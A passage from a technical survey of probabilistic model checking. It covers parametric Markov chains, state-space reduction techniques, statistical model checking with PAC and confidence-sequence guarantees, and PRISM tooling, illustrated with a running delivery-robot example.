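It also allows parameters that can only be 0 or 1, which can represent design options. In a power-management model with 16 such options and two unknown probabilities, it verified all 65,536 designs together in 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking them one by one.

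*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends lifting to models with continuous time and choices. The method first divides time into small steps. Because the model already contains choices, lifting then produces a two-player game in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the parameter values.

### Monotonic parameters

Much of this work is unnecessary if the probability is monotonic in a parameter, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the parameter grows. For the long route, the probability 0.5/(0.5 + x) falls as x grows, so checking the largest x in the region covers all the others. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) gives an algorithm that detects monotonicity on several benchmarks and reports that using it can speed up synthesis by orders of magnitude. Deciding monotonicity in every case is as hard as parameter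 synthesis, so a practical test has to leave some cases undecided.

Suppose a state moves to t with probability p and to u with probability 1 − p. Raising p there does no harm if t is at least as good as u for all parameter values. If the same holds wherever p occurs, the overall probability can't fall as p rises. In the lift example, this test fails because a higher p makes the loss more likely at the first stop and less likely at the second.

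Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025) prove in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* that the general question also reduces to comparing the values of two states. They use this result to find states that always have equal values, and merging these states before checking monotonicity or applying parameter lifting makes both faster.

### Finding good values

When the parameters are design choices, one set of values that meets the requirement is enough. Finding a policy for a POMDP, discussed in the section on policy synthesis, is one such problem. A robot that can't tell a clear corridor from a crowded one must take the short route with the same probability in both, and that probability can be a parameter. Every randomised policy with a given amount of memory then corresponds to a set of parameter values, so finding such a policy is the same problem as finding values for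 a parametric chain.

Junges and colleagues prove that finding parameter values that satisfy an "at least" or "at most" bound is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. The two problems are therefore equally hard up to polynomial-time translation. The corresponding complexity class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Completeness holds even if the chain has no loops and every uncertain step has probability x or 1 − x for some parameter x.

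One direction of the proof is simple, because the equations for reachability probabilities are themselves polynomials. For the other direction, any polynomial inequality has to become a chain. Jansen and colleagues show the method on an example, and a smaller one works as follows. Are there x and y between 0 and 1 with y − 2xy ≥ 1/4? The minus sign is a problem, since probabilities can't be negative, but −2xy equals 2x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x) − 2. Adding 2 to both sides and dividing by 5 turns the question into

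(2/5) · x(1 − y) + (2/5) · (1 − x) + (1/5) · y ≥ 9/20.

The left side is the probability of reaching a target in a small chain. The chain first takes one of three branches, with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Reaching the target then takes two steps on the first branch, with probabilities x and 1 − y, and one step on each of the others.

Region verification, which checks whether all parameter values in a region satisfy a property, is as hard as finding values that satisfy it. Verifying an interval Markov chain, by contrast, takes polynomial time. When the number of parameters is fixed, finding satisfying values takes polynomial time for Markov chains and is in NP for MDPs.

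Large problems therefore call for a search without guarantees. Gradient methods start from some values and repeatedly move them in the direction that improves the result fastest. The gradient comes from differentiating the reachability equations. For the long route, v = 0.5 + (0.5 − x)v gives

v′ = −v + (0.5 − x)v′, and therefore v′ = −v/(0.5 + x).

At x = 0.02 the derivative is about −1.85, so raising the crash probability by 0.01 lowers the delivery probability by nearly 0.02. With many states, computing the derivative for each parameter requires solving another system of linear equations. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021) uses such derivatives to apply gradient descent to parametric chains.

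Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate the gradient from simulated runs instead. For each run, the program adds up the derivatives of the steps' log probabilities and multiplies the sum by the run's final reward. The average over many runs tends to the true gradient. On the long route, a run that turns back k times and then delivers contributes −k/(0.5 − x), and a crashed run contributes 0. The expected contribution is −0.5/(0.5 + x)², which agrees with the equation above.

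This method does not need to store the whole model and also works with continuous states. With 260,000 states and 100 parameters, an exact solver needed more than 200 seconds to compute one gradient, while the time sampling takes depends on the length of the runs. On 100 artificial chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters, sampling improved the reward much more within 100 seconds than exact gradients did, because the exact methods completed only a few steps. Gradients estimated from 10 or 100 runs improved the reward fastest at first but were too noisy to reach the optimum. The method would probably do less well on very rare failures, since few simulated runs would contain one.

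A gradient search can stop at a point that is only locally best. This doesn't matter if the values it finds meet the requirement, which an ordinary model checker can confirm. If they fall short, better values may still exist, and lifting can rule them out on models that it can handle. In experiments, Heck and colleagues used gradient descent to find a good value, then used their method to prove that nothing in the region was better by more than a small margin, down to 10⁻⁵.

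## Reducing and abstracting large state spaces

The methods described so far store at least one number per state in memory, and the number of states grows much faster than the description of the system. This growth is known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combined states. Storing one 8-byte value per state takes 80 GB, not counting transitions, and an eleventh such component multiplies this by ten. Some remedies store the model more compactly or shrink it without changing the answer, while others only give bounds on the answer.

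### Decision diagrams

A multi-terminal binary decision diagram stores a table of numbers as a graph. Each inner node tests one bit of the state, and each leaf holds a number. The program stores identical subgraphs only once and drops any test whose two outcomes lead to the same node.

Suppose a fleet has 30 robots, each working or broken. A table giving the number of broken robots in every state has about a billion entries. A decision diagram can give the same numbers by testing the robots one at a time. After each test, only the number of broken robots found so far matters, so the diagram needs just one node for each possible count at that point. The whole diagram has 465 tests and 31 leaves.

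The diagram loses no information, but how much memory it saves depends on how regular the table is. If each robot has its own probability of being broken, the table's entries for the probability of each combination may all differ. Each entry then needs its own leaf, and the diagram takes more memory than a plain array. Baier and colleagues describe the same problem in model checking, where the model may be regular while the computed values are not. Hybrid engines therefore store the model as a diagram and the values as an array.

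The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. A transition table depends on the bits of both the current and the next state. If a ten-bit component does not change in a step, the diagram has to check that its old and new bits agree. Testing each old bit next to its new one takes 30 nodes, whereas testing all the old bits first takes 3,069.

A model of the children's game Orchard is regular enough to represent compactly. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, a decision diagram with 88 nodes represents the model's 22,469 states, and one with 946 nodes represents its 44,954 transitions.

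### Dense models on graphics processors

Explicit engines store only the positive transition probabilities, which saves little if each state has many successors. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of professors answering a poll. Each professor is away, answering or done, and all of them may change state at every step. Twelve professors have 3¹² = 531,441 combined states but 5¹² ≈ 244 million transitions.

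The tool Tessa never builds the model's transition table. It keeps the current probabilities in an array with one dimension per variable and generates code that computes the next array from the component descriptions. A machine-learning compiler then compiles this code for a graphics processor (GPU). On each of three benchmarks, Tessa was over 100 times faster than the next best tool at the largest size that any other tool could handle.

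The other tools ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the gain comes from the hardware. Li and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the other tools access memory irregularly, which makes them poorly suited to GPUs. Tessa handles only Markov chains and only reachability within a fixed number of steps, and it does not remove the exponential growth. For 20 professors, a single array would take 28 GB, but the GPU used in the experiments had only 11 GB of memory.

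For MDPs with several objectives, *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reports that value iteration on a GPU scales better than Storm and PRISM, except on small models. It also points out that the graph searches before the first update can take more computation than the updates, which limits the overall speedup from faster updates.

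### Bisimulation

Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. A model checker can merge such states. Take a chain with six states, where "delivered" and "crashed" are final and the other four have no labels:

| State | Next states |
|---|---|
| Lobby | west corridor 0.6, east corridor 0.4 |
| Yard | west corridor 0.3, east corridor 0.7 |
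| West corridor | delivered 0.8, crashed 0.1, lobby 0.1 |
| East corridor | delivered 0.8, crashed 0.1, yard 0.1 |

Partition refinement starts with groups that are too large and splits them until they are consistent:

1. Group the states by label. This gives "delivered", "crashed" and a group of four.
2. For each state, add up the probabilities of moving into each group. Both corridors have 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The lobby and the yard stay within the group of four with probability 1. The group therefore splits into the two corridors and the two other places.
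3. Repeat with the new groups. The lobby and the yard both enter a corridor with probability 1, and both corridors lead back to the lobby or yard with probability 0.1. Nothing splits, so the algorithm stops.

The merged chain has four states and the same delivery probability, 0.889. Every PCTL or LTL query about these labels also has the same answer in both chains. The merged chain no longer distinguishes between merged states, so it can't show how often the robot uses the east corridor. To merge two states in an MDP, every action of one must have a counterpart in the other with the same probabilities of entering each group. If the query involves rewards, those must match as well.

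The method requires transition probabilities to match exactly. If the east corridor had a crash probability of 0.11 and a return probability of 0.09, step 2 would separate the corridors. Step 3 would then separate the lobby from the yard, because they enter the west corridor with different probabilities. All six states would remain, although their delivery probabilities differ by less than 0.01.

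Results vary between models. Bisimulation removes 95% of the states in the Orchard model. Baier and colleagues report reductions by a factor of up to 10,000 on MDPs from PRISM's benchmark suite, but minimisation ran out of time or memory on several models. Reducing a model doesn't guarantee a shorter total running time.

Another drawback of minimising a complete model is that the program must build it first. Bisimulation is compatible with parallel composition, so a program can instead minimise the components before combining them. Baier and colleagues mention a model with 1.6 billion states and 7 billion transitions that this approach reduced to a very small MDP.

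### Shortcuts for a single property

Bisimulation preserves the answers to all queries, even if the user has only one. In *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026) reduce the model further by preserving just one LTL property.

One reduction method looks for sequences of labels that have the same effect on the property's automaton as a single label. It can then replace the corresponding steps with one step, as long as this doesn't skip a visit that matters for acceptance. The method removes a state once these shortcuts bypass it on every path.

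The altered corridor chain, in which no two states are bisimilar, shows the difference. For the property "eventually delivered", an unlabelled step followed by another step has the same effect as the second step alone. The method can therefore bypass the yard and then the west corridor, which leaves four states. It stops there because it doesn't bypass states with a self-loop, and the east corridor now has one. The delivery probability from the lobby is still 0.885, but the number of steps has changed, so the smaller chain can't be used to calculate the robot's average number of moves.

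On a model of circuits built from unreliable components, shortcutting reduced the number of states from 18.8 million to 7.9 million and the total time from 1,065 seconds to 494. Bisimulation alone saved only 7 seconds.

Shortcuts can also slow checking down, because removing a state with many incoming and outgoing transitions creates many new ones. In a leader election protocol, removing 17 states raised the number of transitions from 5,268 to 132,103, and checking took six times as long. Shortcutting does not explain all the gains that Matsumoto and colleagues report. Their largest speed-up over plain Storm, 18-fold on a contract-signing protocol, came from other preprocessing in the same tool, which was slightly faster with shortcutting switched off. The method so far covers only Markov chains.

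### Symmetry and partial-order reduction

If components are identical, it is enough to know how many are in each state. Ten identical components with ten states each have 92,378 distinguishable combinations instead of 10¹⁰. Symmetric states are bisimilar, so partition refinement would merge them too. Finding symmetries directly in the model description is usually easier, but it may miss other states that could be merged. Orchard's four kinds of fruit are interchangeable, which probably accounts for most of its 95% reduction. The symmetry disappears if the components have different failure rates, or if a query, such as the probability of picking all the cherries, singles one out.

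Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of steps that don't affect one another. If ten robots each take one such step, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 1,024 combined states and all end in the same state. If the property doesn't depend on the states in between, a model checker can explore a single order with 11 states.

Probabilistic models need a stricter condition, because a policy can react to a random outcome. Suppose one process tosses a fair coin, another guesses heads or tails, and a later step compares the two. The toss and the guess don't affect each other, so the ordinary rules allow the model checker to explore only runs where the guess comes first. The maximum probability of a correct guess in this reduced model is 1/2, but it is 1 in the full model, where a policy can wait for the toss and then guess.

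The stricter rule therefore forbids keeping several alternative actions while postponing a random step that could have come before them. In such a state, the model checker must keep either a single action, here the toss, or all of them. Under this rule, the reduction preserves the maximum and minimum probabilities, but it saves less when processes make many random choices and little when components constantly read each other's variables.

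### Game-based abstraction

Larger savings require merging states that behave differently. For example, the robot with the wearing battery has two, one or no good long trips left. Its maximum delivery probability is 0.945 with a fresh battery. If a program merges the three start states into one abstract state, a long attempt from there crashes with probability 0.02 or 0.22, depending on the battery.

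The merged model contains two choices, the robot's route and the hidden state of the battery. An ordinary MDP would treat them alike, maximizing over both or minimizing over both. The maximum delivery probability is 0.962, when the robot takes long trips and the battery never wears out. The minimum is 0.577, when the robot takes long trips with a worn battery. The maximum is a valid upper bound for the best policy, but the minimum is a poor lower bound because it is calculated with the robot also taking the worse route.

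*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker) separates these choices with a two-player game. One player picks the hidden state, and the other then picks the action. If the first player works against the robot, the result is a lower bound on the maximum probability. Here that player picks the worn battery, the robot responds with the short route, and the bound is 0.889. If both players help the robot, the result is the upper bound, 0.962.

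If the gap is too wide, the program refines the abstraction. *MeGARA* (2014), which applies the technique to models with continuous time, looks for abstract states in which the strategies behind the two bounds disagree, and splits them. In the example, the lower bound relies on a worn battery and the upper bound on a good one, so the first split separates those cases:

| Abstract start states | Lower bound | Upper bound |
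|---|---|---|
| all three merged | 0.889 | 0.962 |
| worn battery separate | 0.927 | 0.962 |
| all three separate | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Checking a requirement of 0.9 takes one split, and checking 0.88 takes none. The method fails when the bounds stay too far apart until the program has separated almost every state, because it has then solved a series of games and still has a model about as large as the original.

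Abstraction is most useful when the original model is infinite. PRISM verifies probabilistic timed automata, which have infinitely many states because their clocks take real values, using the framework from *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska et al., 2010). Storm also applies game-based abstraction to infinite-state MDPs, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges et al., 2020).

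### Exploring only the likely part

In many models, a typical run visits only a tiny fraction of the states. Partial exploration builds just this fraction:

1. Simulate a run from the initial state, picking the action with the highest upper bound in each state.
2. Give each newly discovered state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, unless it is a target or a dead end.
3. Update the bounds backwards along the run.
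4. Repeat until the two bounds for the initial state are close enough.

Suppose the delivery robot also counts its attempts, which makes the state space infinite. If it always takes the short route, it returns to the start six times in a row with probability 10⁻⁶. After exploring six attempts, the program can therefore place the delivery probability between 0.888888 and 0.888889. If both routes are available, exploring 19 attempts gives the same precision.

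These bounds are guaranteed even though the program uses simulation to decide which states to explore. Baier and colleagues cite a method guided by reinforcement learning that achieved a precision of 10⁻⁶ on a mutual exclusion protocol with 10¹³ states by visiting fewer than 2,000 of them.

The method does badly when the probability is spread evenly over a huge number of states, as with 30 components that all change at random. A precision of 10⁻⁶ is also too coarse for an event with probability 10⁻⁸, and improving the precision means exploring much less likely paths. End components cause the same problem as in interval iteration, so the program has to merge them as it finds them.

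### Solving the parts separately

A model of a robot's position in a building with 100 identical floors and 10,000 positions per floor has a million states, but the robot can change floors only by the stairs or the lift. A compositional method analyses one floor at a time and then combines the results. In a Markov chain, each floor reduces to a small table that lists, for each entrance, the probability of leaving by each exit.

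In an MDP, the best policy for a floor depends on what happens beyond its exits. Suppose that under one policy the robot leaves by the stairs with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes, while under another it leaves by the stairs with probability 0.2 and by the lift with probability 0.75. If its chance of final success is 0.8 from the stairs and 0.5 from the lift, the first policy is better, with a success probability of 0.72 against 0.535. If those two chances are swapped, the second is better, with 0.70 against 0.45. Each floor therefore has a Pareto curve, with one objective per exit.

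*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt et al., 2024) avoids computing the whole curve. Its value iteration updates the values at the exits and analyses a floor again when they change, but a cache of earlier results can often answer the new query. Suppose the two policies above were optimal for their respective queries, and the exit values are now 0.78 and 0.5. The first policy achieves 0.702, and the two earlier optima together imply that no policy can exceed 0.708. If the gap between these bounds is small enough, the program can skip the analysis. The paper also gives two stopping rules that make the final answer sound.

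Earlier work on this kind of composition covered reachability and rewards. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) adds the goal of visiting certain states infinitely often with probability 1.

All these methods rely on the parts having few connections between them. A floor with 50 exits would need a Pareto curve with 50 objectives, far more than multi-objective methods can handle. They also assume that the robot is in one part at a time, so they don't help with components that run in parallel and interact at every step.

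### What fits today

Explicit engines routinely handle models with tens of millions of states. Baier and colleagues report measurements from about 2018 in which the largest MDP that Storm's explicit engine could build and solve within 10,000 seconds had about 130 million states. Memory is usually the limit, and keeping most of the model on disk is one way around it.

Decision diagrams make it possible to solve larger models, but how much larger varies widely. In the same measurements, the hybrid engine solved a model with two billion states in 26 minutes. Purely symbolic methods have handled up to 10³⁰ states within seconds, but only for certain very regular classes of systems. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. For one queueing system with 10²⁷⁸ states, an abstraction built by hand with 1.2 million states gave the probabilities to six decimal places.

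Three features can defeat all of these methods:

- **Continuous variables.** The position, orientation and motion of a drone take 12 numbers. Dividing each into 100 levels gives 10²⁴ states. Neighbouring states have slightly different probabilities, so diagrams find little to share and bisimulation finds little to merge. Coarser levels give fewer states but wider bounds.
- **Many interacting agents.** Twenty robots in a building with 10,000 positions have 10⁸⁰ joint positions. Even if the robots are identical, symmetry leaves about 4 × 10⁶¹.
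- **Long memory.** If a controller's next action depends on its last 50 sensor readings, and each reading has four possible values, the memory alone has about 10³⁰ settings.

An engineer who knows the system well may still find an abstraction that works, as in the queueing example. Otherwise the usual fallback is simulation, which stores only the current state of a run but gives statistical estimates instead of guaranteed bounds.

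## Learning a model from data with PAC guarantees

Simulation can start from a program too large to unfold into a Markov chain, or from the trips of a real robot whose exact probabilities are unknown. An unlucky sample can give a wrong answer, so the usual guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which means that the error is at most a stated amount with at least a stated confidence.

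### Counting successful runs

Statistical model checking simulates n independent runs of a Markov chain and counts those that satisfy the property. The fraction of successes, p̂, estimates the true probability p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, so n = 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula. Making the error bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 43% more.

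Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it requires more runs than necessary when outcomes are yes-or-no. The Clopper–Pearson interval instead uses the binomial distribution. It contains every value of the probability p for which neither a count at least as high as the observed one nor a count at least as low would be too unlikely. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence this method needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's.

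The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, can be far too narrow. Suppose a tester simulates 50 runs of the delivery robot under "always long", where the crash probability is 0.038. With probability 0.14, none of the runs crashes, and the textbook formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0. The 95% interval therefore misses the true crash probability at least 14% of the time. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools that let users request a given precision for a probability used a sound method by default.

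Expected rewards are harder to estimate, because a rare run can dominate the average. If one run in 1,000 earns 1,000 and the others earn nothing, the true average is 1, but 61% of all samples of 500 runs contain no reward. On a chain of this kind, the 95% normal interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the modeller knows the largest possible reward. But the total reward collected before reaching a target often has no maximum, and then Budde and colleagues offer only a lower bound in practice, which they compute by setting the largest few samples to 0 and taking the average. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the largest 1.4% of samples are set to 0.

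### Rare failures

Suppose we want to claim with 95% confidence that a failure has probability below one in a million. If the probability were 10⁻⁶ or more, n runs would all succeed with probability at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This bound drops to 0.05 at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about three million runs. If we allow one failure, we need about 4.7 million runs.

A good system can easily fail this test. If the true failure probability is one in two million, three million runs finish without a failure only 22% of the time. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes even more runs than bounding it, about 380 million.

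Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a failure requires three independent faults, each with probability 0.01. If the simulator raises each probability to 0.5, one run in eight fails. Each failed run counts with weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1, so the average is still the true failure probability, 10⁻⁶. The weights depend on the true fault probabilities, so the method doesn't work on a system where these are unknown. A bad choice of new probabilities can also leave some kinds of failure rare but heavily weighted, and the estimate then looks precise but is too low.

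Splitting keeps the probabilities unchanged and restarts runs from states where a fault has already occurred. The simulator first estimates how often the first fault occurs, then starts many copies from the states where it occurred to estimate how often a second follows, and does the same for the third. With 10,000 copies per stage, each stage produces about 100 faults, and the product of the three fractions estimates the failure probability. The simulator must be able to resume from a saved state.

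### Endless runs and open choices

A simulated run has to stop at some point, but the property "eventually reach the goal" sets no limit on the number of steps. For example, the slow state from the section on numerical errors leads to the goal or to failure with probability 10⁻⁷ each per step. If the simulator stops after 1,000 steps and counts the unfinished run as a failure, the estimate is about 0.0001, although the true probability is 0.5. A run that has not reached the goal can safely be stopped only when it is certain that it never will. This is easy to check in most benchmark models, because every dead end is a single state that loops to itself. In general, the check requires some knowledge of the transitions.

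Simulating an MDP also requires choosing a policy. D'Argenio and colleagues note that many tools silently pick actions uniformly at random. For the delivery robot, this gives an estimate of 0.915, which is neither the minimum of 0.889 nor the maximum of 0.962. Most models have far too many policies to simulate each one. But policies share actions, so data on one action in one state can help evaluate every policy that takes that action there.

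### From counts to an interval MDP

The model-based method uses the data in this way:

1. Try the actions in each state and count where they lead. Whole runs serve as well as single steps. As Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, the Markov assumption makes each visit to a state a separate experiment.
2. Compute a confidence interval for every transition probability.
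3. Divide the allowed error among the intervals. If each of m intervals is wrong with probability at most δ/m, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ.
4. Solve the resulting interval MDP for its worst and best case. Unless one of the intervals is wrong, the true value lies between the two.
5. If the gap is too wide, collect more samples where they could narrow it, and repeat.

The delivery robot has two actions with three outcomes each, so a total error probability of 0.05 allows 0.0083 for each of the six intervals. After 10,000 attempts on each route, Hoeffding's inequality gives every estimate a margin of 0.0166. If the observed frequencies match the true ones, the interval for a crash on the long route runs from 0.003 to 0.037. A robot that always takes the long route then delivers with probability between 0.930 and 0.993.

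A robot that starts with a short attempt delivers with probability at most 0.916. The long route guarantees a higher probability, so the maximum doesn't depend on the short route, and further samples should go to the long one. In a larger model, the program usually uses the upper bounds to guide its runs, as in partial exploration.

Clopper–Pearson intervals are much tighter for the same data. The interval for the probability of a crash on the long route shrinks to about 0.016–0.024, and the delivery probability lies between 0.953 and 0.969. Dividing the error probability δ among many transitions increases the required number of samples only slowly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With a million transitions instead of six, Hoeffding's inequality requires about three times as many samples per action for the same margin.

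Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, avoid estimating some transition probabilities. They skip states whose value follows from the graph alone and transitions inside end components. If an action has two outcomes, estimating one probability also gives the other. They also merge several steps into one when only the final exit matters. For the robot, "take the long route until the run ends" becomes a single step whose only outcomes are delivery and crash. On nine benchmark queries, these changes and better intervals matched the older method's precision using between half and less than a hundredth of the samples.

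Those savings rely on the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which Meggendorfer and colleagues treated as sound. Budde and colleagues classify it as unsound because, at high confidence levels, it can miss the true probability p too often when p is close to 0 or 1, as with a rare crash in a large model. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem and saved almost as many samples in the tests of individual improvements.

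### An accurate model and an accurate answer

Learning every transition probability to within some error does not guarantee learning the final probability to within that error. In the slow state, for example, suppose the probabilities of moving to the goal and of failing are each known to lie between 0 and 0.001. Both are then accurate to within 0.001, but the final probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Conversely, the robot's maximum delivery probability can be known precisely while the short route's transition probabilities remain uncertain.

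The learned model may therefore give tight bounds for one query and wide bounds for another. If almost all the samples come from the long route, the bounds on the minimum delivery probability, which depends on the short route, stay wide. These bounds are still correct if the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP, and so are the bounds for every other query, so 95% confidence in the model applies to all the queries together. By contrast, twenty separate simulation estimates, each with 95% confidence, could include one wrong answer on average.

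The guarantee also covers the robust policy computed from the intervals. A policy computed from point estimates has no such guarantee, and the optimisation tends to favour actions whose estimates are too optimistic by chance. In experiments by Suilen and colleagues, such policies were especially likely to perform worse on the true MDP than the learned model predicted.

The same experiments tested intervals that start from a prior guess and narrow as data arrive. Learning with them found optimal policies sooner than learning with PAC intervals, but *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that they are not guaranteed to contain the true MDP. For example, with a prior interval from nearly 0 to 1 that counts as ten samples, 20 crashes in 1,000 trips give an interval of 0.020–0.030. Over many repetitions, such intervals would contain a true crash probability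 of 0.02 only about 55% of the time. More data can make the coverage worse, because the width of the intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in an estimate from N samples shrinks only as 1/√N.

### What the guarantee assumes

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind such methods. The program must have access to the system's exact state and the actions available there. Each trial of an action must be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The program also needs either the possible successors of every action ("grey box") or a positive lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities ("black box").

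If the recorded state omits something that affects the transition probabilities, the intervals converge to the wrong values. For the robot with the wearing battery, pooling 10,000 long attempts gives an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.47 for the delivery rate, which contains neither the rate with a good battery (0.5) nor the rate with a worn one (0.3). More data would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

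Dependent samples make the intervals too narrow even if their centre is right. In the corridor that is clear on some days and crowded on others, a short attempt crashes with probability 0.01 on clear days and 0.19 on crowded days. A log with 100 attempts on each of 100 days has 10,000 entries, but attempts on the same day share the same conditions, so the typical error of the estimated crash rate is about three times what the formula for independent attempts gives. PAC intervals also lose their guarantee if the probabilities change during or after data collection.

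Without known successors or a value for p_min, no finite sample is enough to rule out an unseen outcome. A door that has stayed shut for a million attempts might never open, or might open with probability 10⁻⁹ per attempt. The probability of eventually getting through is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With p_min, the program can rule out an unseen outcome after enough trials, because an outcome with probability at least p_min goes unseen in n trials with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.001, 688 trials are enough.

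This test can fail if p_min is set too high. If the door really opens with probability 0.001 per attempt, it stays shut for all 688 trials about half the time. The program then treats it as a dead end and reports a probability of 0 when the true value is 1. The modeller has to justify p_min from knowledge of the system, because the samples cannot confirm it.

With a fixed log, the program also can't collect missing data. If an action was never tried, the probability of each possible outcome keeps an interval from 0 to 1. The resulting bounds are still correct, but they may be too wide to be useful.

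### The first practical method

Earlier PAC algorithms for unbounded reachability in MDPs were mainly theoretical. On the benchmarks in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), one of them would have needed at least 10¹⁷ simulation steps before its first update. The paper's own method estimates transition probabilities as described above, so it can use even a handful of samples. In the paper's example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. After five trials, four of which end in the dead end, the upper bound on the probability of reaching the target falls from 1 to 0.68.

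The tests covered 11 MDPs and five queries on stochastic games, in which a second player makes some of the choices. Each run had 30 minutes. These are the gaps between the lower and upper bounds for four of the MDPs:

| Model | States | Number of successors known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Rabin's mutual exclusion, 3 processes | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
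| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

When the method was given the number of successors of each action (the grey-box setting), the gap fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 queries and was exactly 0 on eight. Finite samples can't exactly determine a value that depends on unknown transition probabilities, so the graph must have determined those eight answers. When the method was given only p_min, the gap fell below 0.1 on six queries, and on five the method yielded no information.

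Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not divide the allowed error correctly, so the published gaps may be narrower than the stated confidence justifies.

### Checking while the data arrive

A program that repeats the five steps until the gap is small enough checks its data many times. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with probability 95% only at a single sample size fixed in advance. If the program computes such an interval after every 1,000 samples up to 10,000, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true value is about 19%. With unlimited checks, the usual kinds of interval are certain to miss at least once. A program that stops when the data look favourable may stop when its interval misses the true value.

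Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on MDPs reused the full error allowance in every round, which invalidates the proofs of correctness. They could not reliably make the implementations based on Hoeffding's inequality fail, probably because that bound is conservative.

Ashok and colleagues had avoided the problem in their proof by allowing an error of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on. These errors sum to less than δ, but the tenth round is allowed less than a thousandth of δ. The rounds must also get longer, because if the program checks after every 100 samples of an action, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality never falls below about 0.059, however long the program runs.

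A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, are all correct at every sample size. One construction works like a bet against each candidate value q of the unknown probability:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each sample, predict the probability of a success from the earlier samples.
3. After the sample, multiply the capital by the predicted probability of the actual outcome, divided by its probability under q.
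4. Reject q for good once the capital reaches 1/δ.

If q is the true probability, the expected capital stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The interval consists of all values of q not yet rejected.

Suppose a robot has made n attempts without a crash, and the predictor gives the next attempt a crash probability of 1/(n + 2). The capital against a crash probability of 0.1 is then 1/((n + 1) × 0.9ⁿ), which passes 20, the limit for δ = 0.05, after 69 attempts. A test with a length fixed in advance would need only 29. The betting test needs more because it lets us check the result after every attempt and stop at any time.

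ValueTest, the best method in the experiments, applies such a test to all outcomes of an action together and directly bounds the average value of the next state. Kueffner and colleagues also divide the error among states and actions once, then update the bounds as samples arrive, instead of using separate rounds of sampling and solving.

They scored 20 variants by the number of samples each needed relative to the best variant on each model. ValueTest averaged 1.3, and a corrected version of the 2019 method averaged 50. Much of the gain seems to come from interleaving. Clopper–Pearson intervals with a divided error allowance averaged 19 in conventional rounds but 1.6 when interleaved. Ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals are enough for a fixed log analysed only once.

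## Tools, benchmarks and case studies

The mature general-purpose tools for probabilistic model checking are PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset. A user writes a model in a text file, adds queries and gets back numbers and, on request, a policy. The delivery robot takes eight lines in the PRISM language:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 delivered, 2 crashed
  [short] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);
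  [long]  s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.48:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [stop]  s>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "delivered" = (s=1);
```

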